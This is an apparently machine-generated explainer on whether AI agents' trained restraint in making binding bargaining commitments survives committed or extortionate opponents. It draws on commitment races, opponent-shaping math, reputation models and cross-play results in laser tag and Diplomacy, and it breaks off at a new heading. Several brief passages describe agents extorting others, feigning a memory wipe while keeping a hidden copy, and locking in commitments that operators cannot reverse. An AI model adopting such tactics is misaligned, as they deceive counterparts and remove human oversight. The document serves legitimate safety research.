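# Does commitment restraint learned with cooperative partners survive aggressive or committed opponents?

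## What commitment restraint is and why the training partner matters

Commitment restraint is an AI agent's trained disposition to deliberate before making binding strategic commitments. A commitment here is a step that removes the agent's ability to choose a different action or demand later. People commit themselves with contracts, deposits and public vows, most of which leave some way out. An AI system may be able to bind itself more thoroughly, for instance by handing its negotiations to a successor program whose instructions the other side can read but nobody can change. Bargaining theory gives a reason to worry about such steps, because binding oneself early often helps, but two parties who both do it can lose an outcome they both wanted.

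Developers could train an agent out of the habit, but the agent learns from how its training partners behave. Accommodating counterparts make moderate demands, adjust them and do not bind themselves first. A committed counterpart has fixed its demand and will not or cannot change it. An agent trained only with accommodating counterparts may not meet a committed one until after training.

### The game of chicken

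Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the other wins. If both go straight, they crash. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A thinks B will go straight with probability p, swerving earns A −p on average and going straight earns (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Swerving is therefore better when p exceeds one in ten. If B then throws the steering wheel out of the window where A can see it, p becomes 1. A now gets −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so A's best choice is to swerve, and B wins because it removed its own option to swerve.

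The economist Thomas Schelling argued that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (2025) restates this point with the condition that the other side must believe the limit will hold. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel unseen only creates a risk of a crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, therefore uses a visibly discarded wheel as its example of a commitment mechanism in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*.

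Announcing a firm position is weaker than committing to it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six repeated games in which each player formed a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that types "final offer" has therefore not committed itself in the strict sense, although a counterpart may react as if it had.

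Simulated learners show both the benefit and the risk of the steering-wheel trick. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports that in one-off games of chicken, one agent type using what the paper calls a "brute force strategy" had a significant advantage over learners that adapted to it. When two agents of that type met, they settled into crashing.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that consequentialists have a reason to hurry to make commitments, because whoever commits first wins. By consequentialists he means agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how the present situation came about. He describes such an agent as both a bully and a coward. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation is worth more than the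 concession. An agent that commits earlier can therefore steer one that commits later. Which agent counts as earlier depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time.

Agents know least at the start. Kokotajlo grants that they will weigh the value of further thought against that of speed, but he expects the race to push them into committing much sooner than would otherwise be best. In his example, two artificial general intelligences each do a little game theory and resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war, though neither set out to take more than it considered reasonable.

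Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AIs might end up in such fights even if people seldom do. A person can hardly make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. An AI may also find it easier to prove the change to others. Kokotajlo said he held his claims weakly, and he did not predict disaster as the default.

CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a smaller case without vows of punishment. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify that the other has done so. If both lock in their demands during that delay, the demands add up to 120%.

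Two agents can end up in conflict without either being reckless. This example assumes that conflict leaves both with nothing, that two uncommitted agents split the resource equally, and that an uncommitted agent facing a locked demand for 60% accepts the remaining 40%. If q is the probability that the other side has already committed, locking in a demand for 60% yields an average of 60(1 − q) percent of the resource, and waiting yields 50(1 − q) + 40q percent. Locking in therefore yields more whenever q is below 0.2. If both agents estimate q at 0.1, each expects 54% from locking in and 49% from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing.

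CLR warns that an AI may prefer an unconditional demand to a revocable one, which would lapse if the other side turned out to have made an incompatible demand. The AI may reason that a counterpart who knows the demand will lapse has every reason to demand more.

### Restraint, generosity and passivity

Restraint concerns when and how an agent binds itself. It can vary independently of generosity, which concerns how much the agent asks for. An agent that opens by asking for 70% but can still revise that figure is greedy but restrained. An agent that locks in a demand for exactly half before learning anything about the other party is fair-minded but unrestrained, and its demand will still conflict with a locked demand for 60%.

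A restrained agent need not be passive either. It can make offers, argue, reject terms and walk away. In the model that Anthony DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), sets out, an agent that has not yet settled on a bargaining procedure can spend the time thinking, developing new capabilities, or opening and closing the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments. It can also make partial commitments early and put off the full one. Restraint as defined here permits commitment after deliberation; it rules out only the hasty kind. (*Premature commitment* has another meaning in some work on language models. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) it refers to an agent that settles on one reading of its task too early, which has nothing to do with bargaining.)

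The main argument for restraint in early AI systems is that their mistakes could be irreversible. These systems may reason poorly about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and the effects of their mistakes could outlast them. CLR worries that early AIs, or the people directing them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later, including safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that even an AI wiser than its makers might err in ways nobody anticipated.

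Waiting also has drawbacks. Some deals work only while the parties are equally ignorant of the future, just as nobody can insure a house against a fire that has already happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that a general policy of delay would forfeit such deals. CLR itself cautions that interventions against premature lock-in might delay helpful commitments for too long.

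A more awkward objection is that visible restraint may attract the opponents it handles worst. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two bargainers, Alice and Bob. Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's bargaining program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice has an incentive to make her program demand more from anyone who looked, since a party who looks is probably preparing to adapt. Bob can foresee this and may commit without looking. A program that automatically lowers its demands when they conflict with the other side's has the same problem. DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable or rational. Still, an agent known for waiting faces the same risk as Bob, and it needs some way to respond to a counterpart who demands more because it waits.

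### What the training partner teaches

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that led to more reward. In a negotiation, the reward depends on the outcome, which also depends on the partner. If no partner locks in a demand during training, the agent never has to respond to one, so reward never directly shapes how it responds.

*Self-play* trains an agent against copies of itself or against agents trained jointly with it. This supplies endless opponents of matching skill, but those opponents change with the agent. As the agent learns not to bind itself, its copies learn the same, so it stops encountering committed opponents.

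In *cross-play* tests, researchers pair agents that were trained in separate runs. If the agents do much worse together than each did with its own training partners, their earlier success depended on habits they happened to share with those partners. A good cross-play score shows that an agent copes with unfamiliar agents from similar runs, but those agents may all be equally mild.

*Population-based training* puts the agent against a pool of different partners, often including its own earlier versions. The agent can't rely on any single partner's habits, so it has to work out whom it is facing. The results depend heavily on which partners are in the pool. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies, and they learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each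 side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. According to the paper, the need to identify diverse opponents was critical to that result. In the same paper, agents trained against a partner that only adapted to its opponent learned to extort that partner. An agent whose restraint consists of adjusting to others may be vulnerable to the same extortion.

A disposition learned with mild partners may not carry over to aggressive ones. Lukas Finnveden gives a reason for doubt in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Developers can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to behave well in situations they can easily present. But the situations that matter most are strange future ones in which humans no longer fully control their AI systems. Developers cannot easily stage those, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning will affect how the model behaves in them. Finnveden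 adds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training, is somewhat more likely to produce a "shallow" fix that covers only testable cases. He still recommends fine-tuning, along with experiments that vary the training data and use test situations that deliberately differ from those in training. He was writing about AI dispositions in general, such as spitefulness, but an ultimatum from a powerful rival that will not back down is a fair example of a situation that is hard to stage.

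Later experiments suggest that behavior learned in fine-tuning can generalize too little or too much. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* overview lists work in which models learned a trait under one fixed prompt and showed less of it without that prompt, though rewording the prompt during training reduced the drop. It also lists a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saw misaligned answers to unrelated questions in up to half of cases. Neither experiment involved bargaining, but by analogy, restraint could depend on having a mild partner, as the trait depended on its prompt, or it could broaden into a general readiness to yield.

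### When the other side locks in first

Suppose the opponent has already fixed its demand at 60% and the agent knows it. The agent may drop its restraint and bind itself to a counter-demand or retaliation. This is *collapse*, and it ends in the conflict that restraint was meant to prevent. The agent may instead make no binding commitment and accept whatever the opponent demands, which is *capitulation*. A test that only counted binding commitments would miss capitulation, since the agent makes none.

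The agent can also stay unbound and resist, which means refusing the opponent's demand for 60%, keeping a better offer open and accepting that there may be no deal. In a single encounter with an opponent that truly cannot move, an agent that resists loses the 40% it could have had. The best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against that fixed opponent, is to take the 40%. Resisting helps the agent only if future opponents, or this one before it committed, account for the chance that the agent will refuse. A single concession is therefore weak evidence that an agent is exploitable. An agent is exploitable if it predictably concedes to any demand, whether for 60% or 95%.

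Ordinary training for negotiation can push models towards either failure. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models to bargain by reinforcement learning, and phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% of messages in a Craigslist haggling task and from 2% to 43% in one version of a job-interview task. Nothing bound the models to those words, but the reward evidently favoured firm talk. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Its reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance, and reinforcement learning taught the models to close the deal. The paper recommends more diverse training opponents, among other changes.

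No published experiment appears to have trained commitment restraint with mild partners and then tested it against committed ones. CLR plans related evaluations of whether models make high-stakes commitments without first gathering relevant information, despite having the time and tools to do so. Its guide to that work, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* (2026), describes a workflow for testing existing models, not for training restraint and then changing the opponent.

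Researchers have so far tested the question only indirectly. They have paired game-playing agents with partners from other training runs, set flexible bargainers against unyielding ones, studied extortion in repeated games, and pitted cooperative agents, including language models, against defectors and hard bargainers. In a typical study, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a self-interested opponent using a standard learning algorithm easily exploited an agent trained only to cooperate, because the agent put the opponent's welfare ahead of its own. This was a failure of generosity under pressure. Because the agent could not bind itself, the experiment could show something like capitulation but not collapse.

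## A worked example: what training teaches about a locked-in demand

Two agents have 100 units to divide. Each names a demand, and if the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. The agents can talk and revise their demands before they become final, and either can lock in its demand early where the other can see it. One agent has trained only with restrained partners, who adjust their demands and settle at 50–50. It now meets a stranger who has locked in a demand for 60. The agent can ask for 40 and get it, or ask for more and leave both with nothing.

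Nobody appears to have trained agents on exactly this game. We can still use the learning rule to predict how the agent would reply, with or without unyielding partners in its training, but these predictions come from reasoning, not experiments.

### An ultimatum that never comes up in training

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, change an agent's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula for that direction. For an agent that responds to the history of play, it is

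∇J(θ) = Σₕ ρ(h) Σₐ π(a | h) Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters and J for its expected reward. The probability that the agent takes action a after history h is π(a | h), and Q(h, a) is the reward it can then expect. The update weights each history by ρ(h), which measures how often play reaches h, with later moments discounted. A history that never occurs therefore adds nothing to the update, however much reward is at stake there.

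Suppose that, in the history where the other side has locked in 60, the agent's probability p of accepting is the logistic function of a single parameter used nowhere else. The update to that parameter is ρ × (40 − 0) × p(1 − p). If ultimatums turn up in one episode in a hundred (ρ = 0.01) and p is one half, the update is 0.1. If they never turn up, the update is zero, however much the agent would gain by accepting.

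In practice the frequency may not be exactly zero, because early in self-play the copies act almost at random and some of them will lock in demands. This gives the agent a little practice at replying, which tapers off as the copies learn restraint.

Neural networks don't keep a separate parameter for each history, so training on ordinary negotiations also changes how an agent responds to an ultimatum. The direction of that change can depend on details that seem unrelated to ultimatums. Suppose that training partners sometimes open by demanding 55 and come down to 50 if the agent refuses. The agent gets 45 immediately if it accepts, or 50 a round later if it holds out. If a round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 5%, holding out is worth 47.5, and training strengthens the habit of refusing demands above half. If the reduction is 15%, holding out is worth only 42.5, and training strengthens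 the habit of accepting those demands. Neither agent ever locks in a demand, and both do fine with their partners. If their habits carry over to the stranger's demand for 60, the first agent will refuse it and the second will accept.

An agent that refuses the demand has not bound itself, so its restraint has not yet collapsed. The agent may have learned a general reluctance to lock in, or a reluctance that applies only while the other side is still adjusting. Accommodating partners are always adjusting, so both dispositions would produce the same behavior in training with them.

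Some theory covers how policy gradients extrapolate, though for much simpler problems. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how controllers for linear systems perform from starting states absent in training. Extrapolation depended on how much of the system's range the controller explored from the starting states used in training. They suggest choosing those training states deliberately. The counterpart in bargaining would be to begin some training episodes just after the other side has locked in its demand.

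After pretraining, when it learns to predict human text, a language model already has some tendency in how it replies to a locked-in demand. That text includes examples of people giving in to ultimatums and of people responding with their own. Further training with mild partners changes the parameters that produce the reply but never rewards or penalizes the reply itself, so the model could fail in either way.

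### Adding partners who never yield

Adding unyielding partners to training, the obvious fix, teaches a reward-maximizing agent to capitulate to them. Suppose that 2% of training partners lock in a demand for 60 before the agent speaks. Accepting gives the agent 40 and refusing gives it 0, so reward from those episodes always favors acceptance. Cutting the share to 0.2% makes learning about ten times slower but doesn't change its direction. Raising the locked demand to 95 doesn't either, since accepting still gives the agent 5.

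Accepting is the right reply to those partners, who would have demanded the same from anyone. But during training, the agent's willingness to accept never affects the demands it faces. A later counterpart that can study the agent will see that it accepts everything, and can ask for 95.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, training against fixed partners also produced adaptable agents that could be extorted. Each fixed partner had five set probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents trained only against these partners learned to identify which one they faced and settle on the best response within a 100-round episode. When agents instead spent half their episodes with other learners, their attempts to extort each other ended in cooperation, so fixed partners may be useful in a training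 pool that also contains learners. However, no player in that game could make a binding commitment, and the fixed strategies still reacted to the agent's moves.

Suppose instead that the opponent learns which demand earns more. If the agent accepts 60 with probability p, the ultimatum earns the opponent 60p on average, while a demand for 50 earns 50. The ultimatum earns more only if p exceeds five in six, so the opponent would learn to demand 50 from an agent that refuses 60 slightly more often than one time in six. Proposals to refuse with a calibrated probability are based on this idea.

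Ordinary policy gradient doesn't learn this, even against an opponent that learns. Each update treats the opponent's current behavior as fixed, and once the ultimatum has been made, accepting yields a higher reward. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, analyzed a game closely related to the demand game. A proposer with $10 offers the responder either $5 or $2, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The responder's ordinary gradient always favored accepting the $2, with a strength proportional to how often the proposer made unfair offers. The proposer had an incentive to become fairer only while the responder accepted fewer than five in eight unfair offers.

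Hutter then gave the responder Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an opponent-shaping algorithm that accounts for how the agent's policy will affect the opponent's next update. (Advantage Alignment is a newer algorithm with the same aim.) When the proposer's assumed learning rate was high enough, the responder's gradient pointed away from accepting in some regions of the parameter space. A more conservative algorithm, Stable Opponent Shaping, never produced that reversal in this game.

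The same mathematics shows where a reversal would occur in the 60–40 game. Let q be the probability that the opponent demands 60. The ordinary gradient on acceptance is 40q·p(1 − p). The simplest version of LOLA subtracts η·60(50 − 40p)·q²(1 − q)²·p(1 − p), where η is the learning rate that the agent attributes to the opponent. With p at one half and η at 1, the numbers are:

| Opponent demands 60 | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total |
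|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 50% of the time | +5.00 | −28.1 | −23.1 |
| 99% of the time | +9.90 | −0.04 | +9.86 |

A positive total means that the agent becomes more willing to accept. The agent learns to refuse only in the middle row, where the opponent is still undecided. In this model, an opponent that is nearly certain either way barely changes in one learning step, so the agent gains little by trying to influence it. A fully committed opponent doesn't learn at all, so refusing its demand forfeits the 40 without changing its behavior.

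Opponent shaping can also lead to collapse. In Hutter's version of chicken, some learners got their opponents to swerve by moving towards going straight unconditionally. When both players tried this, both could end up going straight. Assuming that the opponent would adapt faster (a higher η) didn't reliably help. A LOLA learner with η set to 10 averaged a payoff of 1.0 against one with η set to 3, which averaged 39.4.

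Responders can also learn to refuse low offers through repeated encounters. *Decoding fairness* (2024) studied the ultimatum game with Q-learning, in which agents estimate the long-run value of each action from experience. Agents that learned slowly and weighted future rewards heavily tended to propose fair offers and refuse low ones. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise attributes these refusals to responders' expectation of future reward. But the preference for fair offers weakened as the low offer approached half, and in *Decoding fairness* the fair and low options were about equally common when the low offer was 45%. A stranger whose demand leaves the responder 40% is thus likely to be refused less often than one whose demand leaves 10%.

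### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic explanation of the stranger's tactic, illustrating the advantage of limiting one's own options with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just announces a limit of $16,000, the seller won't believe him, because she knows he would go higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. The seller's best choice is to take the $16,000. The stranger in the demand game could do the same by staking 60 units on not settling for less than 60.

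The tactic can fail if the seller finds the third party and pays a small sum to cancel the bet. An AI agent's commitment could fail in a similar way if its operator can still reach the agent and change its instructions.

Schelling also imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows what the other would accept, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But when they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can back down. A party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no message can deter it and only the other side's restraint can prevent a stalemate.

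In another variant, only some people can make binding vows, and everyone knows who they are. They can make final offers, while everyone else can only haggle. An agent that will never bind itself is in the same position as the people who can't, at least if its counterparts know this about it.

### Bluffing and the war of attrition

Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining between players who can't tell at the outset whether their opponent is obstinate or flexible. Each player has a small chance of being obstinate, in which case they always demand the same share, accept that share or better, and reject anything less. Flexible players can change their demands and dislike delay.

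When offers come often, a player known to be flexible gives in almost immediately to an opponent who may be obstinate. So when two flexible players meet, neither wants to be the first to reveal their flexibility. Both imitate obstinate players by repeating their demands and waiting, which economists call a *war of attrition*.

Suppose both sides demand 60, both discount delay at 5% a day, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. A flexible player can give in at any time and take 40. By waiting a day, it loses about 2 units, which is 5% of 40, but if the opponent concedes, it gets 20 more than it would by giving in. It is therefore willing to wait only if the opponent has at least about a 10% chance of conceding that day. In equilibrium, each side concedes at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

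Each day without a concession makes it more likely that the opponent is truly obstinate. After about 30 days, any flexible player has conceded, so if neither side has, both are certain that the other is obstinate. A flexible player gets 40 on average, no more than it would have got by conceding on the first day. The pair loses over 20 units of value to delay. They fail to agree only if both are obstinate, which happens one time in 400.

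In general, player i concedes at the rate λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1), where α is a player's demand as a fraction of the total and r its discount rate. If zᵢ is the chance that player i is obstinate, its flexible type would finish conceding at time Tᵢ = −ln(zᵢ)/λᵢ. Both sides have to finish together, so the player with the longer time must make up the difference by sometimes giving in at the very start. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the formula for how often. It yields these results for flexible players in the demand game:

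| Case | Who may give in at the start | Agent expects | Stranger expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides alike, as above | Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of obstinacy is 1% for the agent and 20% for the stranger | Agent, 95% of the time | 40 | 59 |
| Stranger discounts delay at 10% a day | Stranger, 78% of the time | 55.5 | 40 |
| Agent demands 50 instead of 60 | Stranger, 45% of the time | 44.5 | 50 |

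In the second row, an agent known to be pliable does badly. Abreu and Gul show that as one player's chance of being obstinate falls to zero, its opponent comes to expect the largest share that any obstinate type demands. Training against fixed partners left the agent exposed in the same way. Commitment restraint need not have this effect, because an agent that never binds itself can still refuse a demand. In the model, the outcome depends on whether opponents think the agent might hold out.

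The last row is more encouraging. A moderate demand makes a player stronger, because the opponent gives up less by accepting it and so has less reason to wait. When obstinacy is very rare on both sides and players can choose from a wide range of demands, delay disappears and player i gets about rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ) of the total, so equally patient players split it evenly.

People behave somewhat as the model predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory versions of the game, and their subjects imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced. They also found evidence that some people took an acquiescent position from their opening demand. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* adds to the model obstinate players who walk out unless the other side accepts their demand. The deal then becomes efficient, and power shifts towards the player who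 can influence the deadline.

### Where trained agents depart from the model

If the agent can verify that the stranger's demand for 60 is locked, there is no war of attrition, because waiting cannot produce a concession. A flexible player in the model takes the 40 at once. Abreu and Gul's theory applies when the demand might be a bluff.

Another problem is that the model requires a known loss from delay for each side, whereas an AI agent may lose almost nothing by waiting a day. If the agent's negotiation has a fixed number of turns, the last refusal ends the talks, so no slow contest is possible.

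The obstinate types are also unrealistically rigid. Abreu and Gul discuss a type that asks for one amount but would accept 80% of it. A stranger of this type who demanded 60 would accept 48, so an agent that offered 50 would get a deal. The outcome could then depend on who makes offers and when, which it can't in the basic model.

A software agent may also remember differently from the players. *Conditional Recall* describes a carpet buyer who offers $4,000 to a vendor asking $10,000. The buyer can choose to forget how long they have been haggling, and the vendor can see that choice. The buyer then keeps repeating the same offer, and in the equilibrium the paper constructs, the vendor concedes. An agent that wipes its memory between turns could gain the same advantage, but only if its opponent can verify the wipe, and the agent could keep a hidden copy of the conversation.

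The least realistic assumption is that players know how common obstinate types are. Abreu and Gul's players use that figure to work out when to concede. An agent trained only with accommodating partners has never met an obstinate one, so it has had no reward signal to correct its guess about how common they are.

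## Laser tag and Diplomacy: self-play agents among partners from other training runs

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) found that agents lost much of their score in a simple laser tag game when paired with agents from other training runs. Four years later, the same problem appeared on a much larger scale in the board game Diplomacy. Players in these games can't bind themselves to a demand, so the results are about unfamiliar partners in general and apply only indirectly to committed ones.

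### Laser tag

Two agents move around a small maze, and each sees only 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. Each can fire a beam of light. An agent hit twice goes back to a starting point, and the shooter scores a point. Agents lose no points when hit, so two agents that keep finding each other can both score well.

The agents learned independently, which means that each one treated the other as part of its surroundings. Lanctot and colleagues ran the training five times and changed only the random seed, the number that sets a program's chance choices. Every run produced a player 1 and a player 2. The researchers then paired each player 1 with each player 2 and averaged the pair's combined score over 100 episodes. They call the resulting grid a *joint-policy correlation matrix*. On small2, the smallest of three maps, it looked like this:

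| | Player 2, run 0 | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

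The pairs on the bold diagonal trained together. Their mean score, D, is 30.44, while the mean of the other twenty pairs, O, is 20.03. The *average proportional loss* is (D − O)/D, or 34.2% here.

Scores varied widely around that average. Nine of the twenty pairs from different runs scored above 25, and five scored below 12. Player 2 from run 3 scored at most 11.0 with everyone except its own training partner, yet that partner scored at least 26.2 with everyone. A developer who tested an agent with only one or two partners from other runs could easily misjudge how well it plays with unfamiliar partners.

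The loss was larger on bigger maps, where the agents saw less of what was going on, and exceeded 70% on the biggest. It almost vanished in two other games, one in which agents gathered apples and another in which both scored when both had reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these games didn't require coordination.

Because the matrix adds the two players' scores, it can't show who lost, which would matter a great deal in bargaining. If an agent in the 100-unit demand game gives in to a locked demand for 60, the pair still collects 100 units, the same as in a 50–50 split, so the measured loss is zero. The matrix would show a loss only when a deal failed. The paper's general version of the measure, for asymmetric games and games with more players, keeps a separate matrix for each player and would show the concession.

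### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones:

1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play the players' policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a *meta-strategy* for each player, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies.
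4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's meta-strategy. Those opponents don't learn, so the new policy approximates a best response to the mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table, fill in the missing payoffs and go back to step 3.

The final agent draws one of its policies at random, using the meta-strategy's probabilities.

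Several older methods differ only in step 3. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the newest finished opponent, and fictitious play weights all past opponents equally. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by being the only one to switch. Lanctot and colleagues warned that responses to an equilibrium may overfit to it, or fail in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

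For the laser-tag experiments they used a faster approximation, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). It trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against stored copies of policies at its own level and below. With ten levels, the results were:

| Game and map | Independent, own partner | Independent, other runs | Loss | DCH, own partner | DCH, other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
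| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Apple gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

(The printed averages for small3 imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so that row contains an error.) On small4, pairs from different training runs nearly tripled their combined score, and pairs that had trained together lost only 7% of theirs. Five levels did almost as well there as ten, with a loss of 15.6%, compared with 24.6% for three levels.

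PSRO would discover committed opponents in the demand game on its own, but, like other training against fixed opponents, it would teach the agent to give in to them. Suppose that 60 is the only demand a player can lock in, and that each side starts with a restrained policy, which splits 50–50 with its own kind and accepts 40 from anyone who has locked in. The best response to that policy is to lock in 60. Once both policies are in the table, the symmetric equilibrium locks in 20% of the time and stays restrained 80% of the time, and either choice earns 48. A policy that stays unbound and refuses anything below 50 earns only 40 against this mixture, so PSRO would not add it, and the finished agent would accept 40 from committed opponents whenever it had not locked in itself.

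If the developers also penalized locking in for every policy in the pool, the committed opponent would never appear, just as in self-play.

Lanctot and colleagues found a related trade-off in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. PSRO and DCH won more from a set of fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play did, but neural fictitious self-play became harder to exploit. The researchers suggest that PSRO and DCH may approximate an equilibrium less precisely in return for adapting to the range of play seen in training.

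### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another unit's move, including a rival's, but the support works only if it matches the move exactly. The no-press version bans messages, so players can signal only through their orders. In a draw, players share the score in proportion to the squares of their supply-center counts.

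In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one neural network proposes orders for every player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among those orders, then looks for small changes to the orders that would do better against that equilibrium. Training adjusts the networks to predict the results.

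DORA excelled in a two-player variant, France against Austria. Five of the top 29 players on a Diplomacy website, including the highest-ranked, played 26 games against it after as much practice as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained an opponent to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of games. On each turn, this exploiter could run DORA and see the probabilities of DORA's orders before choosing its own. Giving DORA extra search during play only cut the exploiter's win rate to 85.8%. An agent can therefore beat the best human players available and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained against it. A restrained agent that copes with tough human negotiators might have the same weakness.

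In Diplomacy, a seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If the two agents were equally strong, each player would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. DipNet imitates human games, and SearchBot adds lookahead to a network trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU was first trained on human games and then improved through self-play. Each row gives the lone agent's score.

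| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA scored slightly below average among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among DORAs scored almost nothing. DORA also did poorly with agents from a second training run that used a different seed. A lone agent from one run scored 7.5% among six from the other, and the reverse pairing gave 3.2%. A difference in skill can't explain both low scores, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it was the lone agent.

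Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game's several incompatible equilibria. Suppose two players want to attack a third together. One can attack while the other supports, or they can swap roles, and each arrangement is stable once both expect it. If each follows a different arrangement, they both attack or both support, and the plan fails. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one set of these conventions, so a player who learned a different set can't find allies among them.

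Further self-play also eroded habits learned from people. The hybrid scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but 28.4% after 300,000. A fixed network trained on human play proposed the orders throughout its training games. When the researchers let that network learn too, the score after 100,000 updates was 20.5%, compared with 34.3% for the hybrid. By analogy, a language model might learn sensible replies to threats from human text, then lose them while practicing with copies of itself.

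A lone agent in these tests faced six players who shared one set of habits. None of the six had committed to a course of play, since an order lasts only one turn. The low scores show the effect of mismatched expectations, which is a different problem from facing an opponent whose aims are known exactly but can't be changed.

### Anchoring self-play to human behavior

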